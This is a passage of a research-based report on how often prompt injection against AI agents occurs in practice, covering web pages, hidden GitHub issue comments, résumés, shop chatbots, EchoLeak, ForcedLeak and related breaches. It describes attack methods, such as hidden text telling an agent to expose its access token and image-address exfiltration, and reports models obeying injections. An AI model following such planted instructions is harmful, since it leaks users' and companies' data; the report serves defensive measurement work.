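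Khodayari and colleagues added injections found through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387, and sorted them by purpose, with some in more than one category. More than half, almost 8,900, were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by requesting nonsense such as a list of random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 to make bots reveal themselves. In 1,521 cases the aim was to improve someone's reputation, and 502 of those called for a positive review. Only 13 injections were meant to extract secrets or system prompts.

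An agent that compares products may encounter more injections than average. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, but shopping and job sites had higher rates even among popular sites. Injections also tend to persist, since 65.8% of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier already contained one then.

### What a keyword search misses

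A keyword search finds only injections that use the expected words. It would miss the planted kettle review, which describes emailing the customer's details as routine procedure and contains none of the usual phrases. It would also miss a forged "damage confirmed" field, which contains no instruction. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss injections in other languages, encoded text and images. It also can't find pages behind a login or text that a site shows only to AI agents. They therefore treat their count as a lower bound on explicit written injections.

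Keyword searches also produce many false alarms. Fewer than half of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl were real injections. The problem is worse on GitHub, where programmers often discuss attacks. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, 116 of the remaining 123 matches were false alarms. Many were ordinary English, such as "return exactly", or security reports that quoted an attack.

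### Attacks on GitHub projects

Nakibly and Babo then looked for ways to hide text instead of ways to word it. In most public projects, anyone with a GitHub account can file an "issue" (a bug report or request), and many projects now have agents that sort issues or review code. An issue's author can put text in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives if it reads the raw text.

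Their study, from November 2026, covers 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments posted between August 2025 and September 2026. About 4.9 million contained hidden text. Two language models picked out the items that seemed to address an AI agent, and the researchers then removed text that GitHub had copied from the projects' own templates. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and confirmed 2,281 as messages to AI agents, or 16 per million items studied.

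Only 43 of these hidden messages were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Two-thirds of the messages came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example to stop two agents from working on the same issue. Most of the rest were settings for AI reviewers or restrictions on contributors' agents. The rate of hidden messages more than doubled between June and September 2026 because of the projects' own coordination, while attacks showed no clear trend.

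Nakibly and Babo compare their 16 per million with about 13 per million on the web. The web figure is all 15,387 injections, including those from the two server search engines, divided by the number of addresses in Common Crawl. Counting only the injections found in Common Crawl gives about ten per million addresses, which is still the same order of magnitude.

The attackers chose their targets carefully. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed an agent that the project itself ran, and 19 were in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only from the project's workflow files. One issue filed with Google's Gemini CLI looked like an ordinary bug report, but hidden text told the agent that checks for duplicate reports to copy its access token to a place where a later step might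 expose it. An issue for Microsoft's agent framework included a false note saying that someone had already reviewed the report and that the agent must let it through.

One account filed 11 of the 43 attacks in its own projects, requiring any agent that worked on them to promote the account. Six other attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, so some of the attackers may have been looking for bug bounties. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because such a service can receive a real password. They work for Radware, which sells security products, but they have published every finding with the reason for its label.

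### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants have a more obvious motive for prompt injection than most website owners. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The researchers' program looked for text invisible to a human reader, such as white letters on a white page, and had a language model decide whether the applicant had hidden it to influence screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

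More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords, such as programming languages, but no instruction. The researchers' percentages imply that about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400 of all those examined, contained an instruction like "recommend immediate hiring". Hidden keywords predate language models. The flagged share was 0.6–0.8% between 2019 and 2023, when applicants were trying to fool ordinary keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

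Zhang and colleagues call 1% a conservative lower bound, but their own checks don't fully support that. They estimate that about 14% of the program's flags were wrong, which would make the true share slightly lower. They also inspected 100 résumés that both detection methods had passed and found no hidden text, but the methods could still have missed up to about 3% of such cases, so the true share could be well above 1%.

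The researchers didn't test whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job. hireEZ has built both detection methods into its product, so it benefits if employers think the problem is common.

### Shops whose chatbots read reviews

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence about the shop's situation. The paper examines 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites, and reports them on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Fifteen of the plugins can automatically collect text from the owner's website, but none of those 15 separates the owner's product descriptions from customers' reviews.

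To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. They asked the chatbots at those 36 shops why a particular customer had complained about a particular product. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews, so an attacker could have fed text to those chatbots by posting a review.

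The result is often quoted as 13% of shops, but it was 36% among shops that displayed reviews. With a sample of 100, the range for all shops using the plugin is about 8% to 21%. The true share is probably higher than 13% because the researchers asked at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers. The result also doesn't give *R*, the share of conversations in which a chatbot reads a review.

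Kaya and colleagues planted nothing on real sites, and they don't know whether any of the shops' reviews contained an injection. They did carry out a different attack on live chatbots. In eight plugins, the visitor's browser sent the whole conversation history with each message and the plugin didn't check it, so a visitor could insert a message that appeared to come from the developer. The researchers used forged developer messages on 300 sites to request the chatbot's private instructions. This worked on 56% of sites, compared with 1% when they simply asked.

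The maker of the most popular plugin fixed the forged-history flaw within about two months. Another maker replied that some customers' workflows depend on changing messages, and added only a warning to its logs. Neither had done anything about the reviews when the study came out.

### Whether models obey the injections people actually plant

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the web injections on 13 models. They gave each model the affected page in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

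Across all models, 3.9% of injections were obeyed when the page arrived as plain text and 1.1% when it arrived as HTML, the code behind the page. Small models obeyed 8% of the plain-text injections. Plain text removes the signs that a sentence was invisible to human readers, so the model may take it for ordinary content. Errors complicate the comparison because they ended 20.3% of the HTML runs, mostly when a page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still obeyed it.

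Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 GitHub attacks against five models, using imitation tools that recorded calls without running them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models carried out none. But Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, so a stranger could still stop it from handling an issue. When the researchers removed the hidden comments, no model took the actions the attackers wanted.

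Each model had only one turn, and the instructions were simplified versions of those in real projects. The one example from a live project was harmless. The company Fleet hid a request in its template asking any agent to identify itself, and in the case the researchers looked at, the agent did.

Kaya and colleagues built a chatbot for a water bottle company, then tried to make it search for a rival brand and show the customer the results by adding a comment to a product page. Even with strict instructions from the developer and the comment correctly labelled as tool output, the attack worked about 5–10% of the time. Other ways of inserting the text raised the success rate up to fivefold. Seven of the 17 plugins put retrieved text in the developer role, whose instructions models give the most weight. A LangChain developer who pastes search results into the system prompt makes the same mistake.

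The models in that experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Most of the injections on the web and GitHub are crude. Skilled attackers in the Gray Swan competition got much better results by revising their wording until something worked. Nobody has measured how many attackers outside such contests do the same.

### What a hijacked chatbot can do

Most website chatbots could do little damage when Kaya and colleagues studied them. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025. By April, 144 chatbots, on about 2% of the sites using the plugin, had at least one tool switched on. Forty-two of these chatbots had tools written by the site's own developers. Leaked descriptions suggested such tools could look up orders, recover passwords and write emails, though the researchers didn't try them on live sites.

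That count is more than 18 months old, and companies have since connected many more agents to their systems. In their study of database servers, Ma and colleagues found that setup instructions usually request more access than the code needs, but no survey covers the permissions that companies grant to agents in their private systems.

A chatbot without tools can still mislead customers, show them harmful links, or cost its owner money. After Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw, the maker of the most popular plugin added a rule against writing code, probably because visitors had been using shops' chatbots as free programming assistants.

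In July 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reported a more serious case. Rein Security, a security company, had found a chain of flaws in a major retailer's assistant that could let an attacker get around its security controls. Rein Security has a commercial interest in such findings, and because it didn't name the retailer, outsiders can't check how typical the assistant was. The case is good evidence that a large retailer can deploy an assistant with serious flaws, but it isn't evidence that criminals exploited them.

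### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

Two attacks on enterprise software show how an assistant can leak data without a tool for sending messages. In June 2025, Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions written as if for a human reader, which gets them past Microsoft's injection filter.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
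3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential information into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker. The request passes through a Microsoft service that the page's security rules allow.

The employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

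Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, in September 2025. Many companies have a web form for inquiries from potential customers, and Salesforce stores the submissions as sales leads. Noma's researchers put instructions in the form's long description field. When an employee asked the agent about the lead, the agent collected other customers' details and put them in an image address. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those had expired, and the researchers bought it for about $5. Salesforce recovered the domain and tightened the restrictions.

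The security company Zenity has demonstrated similar attacks on several assistants. It distinguishes defences that depend on the model's behaviour from "hard boundaries", such as blocking image addresses in Copilot. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, hard boundaries can reliably stop some attacks but limit what the product can do, and Zenity says vendors often relax them under competitive pressure. ForcedLeak also showed that a list of approved addresses protects customers only while someone checks who owns them.

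Rubrik Zero Labs (2026), part of a company that sells data security, used one malicious document to attack a widely used enterprise assistant. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within about ten days, according to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026). These demonstrations show that the products had flaws, but not how many customers were attacked.

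### Stolen tokens and exploited servers

In August 2025, attackers carried out the largest confirmed theft involving a commercial chat agent without having to fool a model. They stole the OAuth tokens that many companies had used to connect Drift, an AI chat agent, to their Salesforce systems, and used the tokens to copy customer records. Drift belongs to the sales software company Salesloft, and companies put it on their websites to talk to potential customers.

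Google's security researchers estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the copied records for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them. Salesloft said the attackers had first entered its GitHub account months earlier.

A company using Drift could have lost its data even if its model had resisted every prompt injection. Tokens with narrower permissions would have helped, because an agent that only creates sales leads doesn't need to read old support conversations.

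Attackers have also broken into servers running Langflow, which began as a visual editor for LangChain and lets people build agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Langflow's function for checking whether Python code was valid ran parts of the code instead of only inspecting it, and it didn't require a login. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore run their own code on it.

Langflow fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in version 1.3.0. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in May 2025, though the list doesn't give the number of victims. In June, the security company Trend Micro described attackers using the flaw to install Flodrix, malicious software that makes a server take part in attacks on other systems. Like the LangGraph flaws that Porat found, it let attackers run code without involving the model.

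### Which cases caused harm

| Case | Status | How the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Private instructions taken from live chatbots | Demonstrated by researchers | Forged conversation history |
| The retailer's shopping assistant | Demonstrated by researchers | A chain of flaws |
| EchoLeak and ForcedLeak | Demonstrated by researchers | Instructions in an email or web form |
| Rubrik's attack on an enterprise assistant | Demonstrated by researchers | A malicious document |
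| Hostile injections on web pages | Attempted | Mostly requests for nonsense |
| 43 attacks on GitHub | Attempted | Hidden comments |
| Hidden text in résumés | Attempted | Mostly keywords |
| Salesloft Drift | Confirmed harm | Stolen access tokens |
| Langflow servers | Confirmed harm | Code execution without a login |

"Attempted" means that someone planted the text but nobody has reported whether it worked, so some attempts may have succeeded. Of the 43 GitHub attacks, 34 were still online with their hidden text intact in November 2026, where any agent that read the affected issues could still receive it.

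The Decoder also mentions a chatbot that transferred $47,000 after a single prompt. The money was real, but the transfer took place in a hacking competition, so it belongs in neither of the last two groups.

In both cases of confirmed harm, attackers used older methods than prompt injection. That may partly reflect which attacks investigators can detect. Using a stolen token leaves a record of unusual requests, and malware shows up in a server's processor and network use. But an agent tricked by prompt injection into emailing a customer's address to a stranger makes the same kind of tool call as it does in normal use.

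### Why detection counts aren't attack counts

Security companies often publish the number of attacks their products have detected. Such figures can differ greatly from the number of real attacks, even if the detector is fairly good.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000 and never misses an attack. If one item in 3.3 million is an attack, as on GitHub, the detector will raise about 3,300 false alarms for every real attack.

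Nakibly and Babo could measure this effect because they reviewed their results by hand. Their second model labelled 1,019 of the items that remained after the template check as attacks, but only 32 of those were real. It labelled the other 11 real attacks, about a quarter of the total, as something milder. Publishing the model's count would have overstated the number of attacks by a factor of about 24.

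General-purpose detectors did no better on résumés. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but more than 99% of the résumés it flagged had no hidden text. PromptArmor caught seven and PromptGuard five. Most of the hidden text listed ordinary job skills, so a detector that checks only the words has no suspicious wording to find.

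Growth figures can mislead for similar reasons. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google's report doesn't estimate how common these injections are, so they could still be rare despite the increase. Security companies also mainly see data from their own customers, who may face more attacks than other companies or worry about them more, and these security companies benefit from high counts.

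### Why there is no overall incident rate

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of incidents and the number of opportunities for one to occur, but nobody knows how many agents companies run or how many tasks those agents perform. The web, GitHub and résumé studies all divide by the number of documents, which doesn't account for how many agents read each one. Thousands of agents may read a popular document, and a document that no agent opens can't hurt anyone.

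The number of incidents is just as uncertain. Of the 15 chatbot plugins that collect third-party text, 13 don't show the owner which passages the chatbot retrieved. A shop owner using one of those 13 could read every conversation and still not find the review that caused a strange answer.

Companies that discover an attack may keep it private. Duties to report a breach usually depend on what data leaked, so a notice to customers might not mention that an agent was involved. The CVE system records flaws but doesn't track who was attacked through them. For example, EchoLeak has a CVE, although Microsoft reported that no customers were affected.

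Even with complete records, people would still disagree about which incidents to count. Counting the Drift theft as an AI agent incident adds more than 700 victims to the total, but a definition limited to attacks that manipulate a model would exclude it.

The shop can estimate its own risk more accurately than any published average would. It can log how many conversations call *search_reviews*, check new reviews for sentences addressed to software, and post harmless injections in a test copy of the shop to measure how often the agent obeys them. The fourth factor needs no statistics, because the developer can list every action that the agent's tools and credentials allow.
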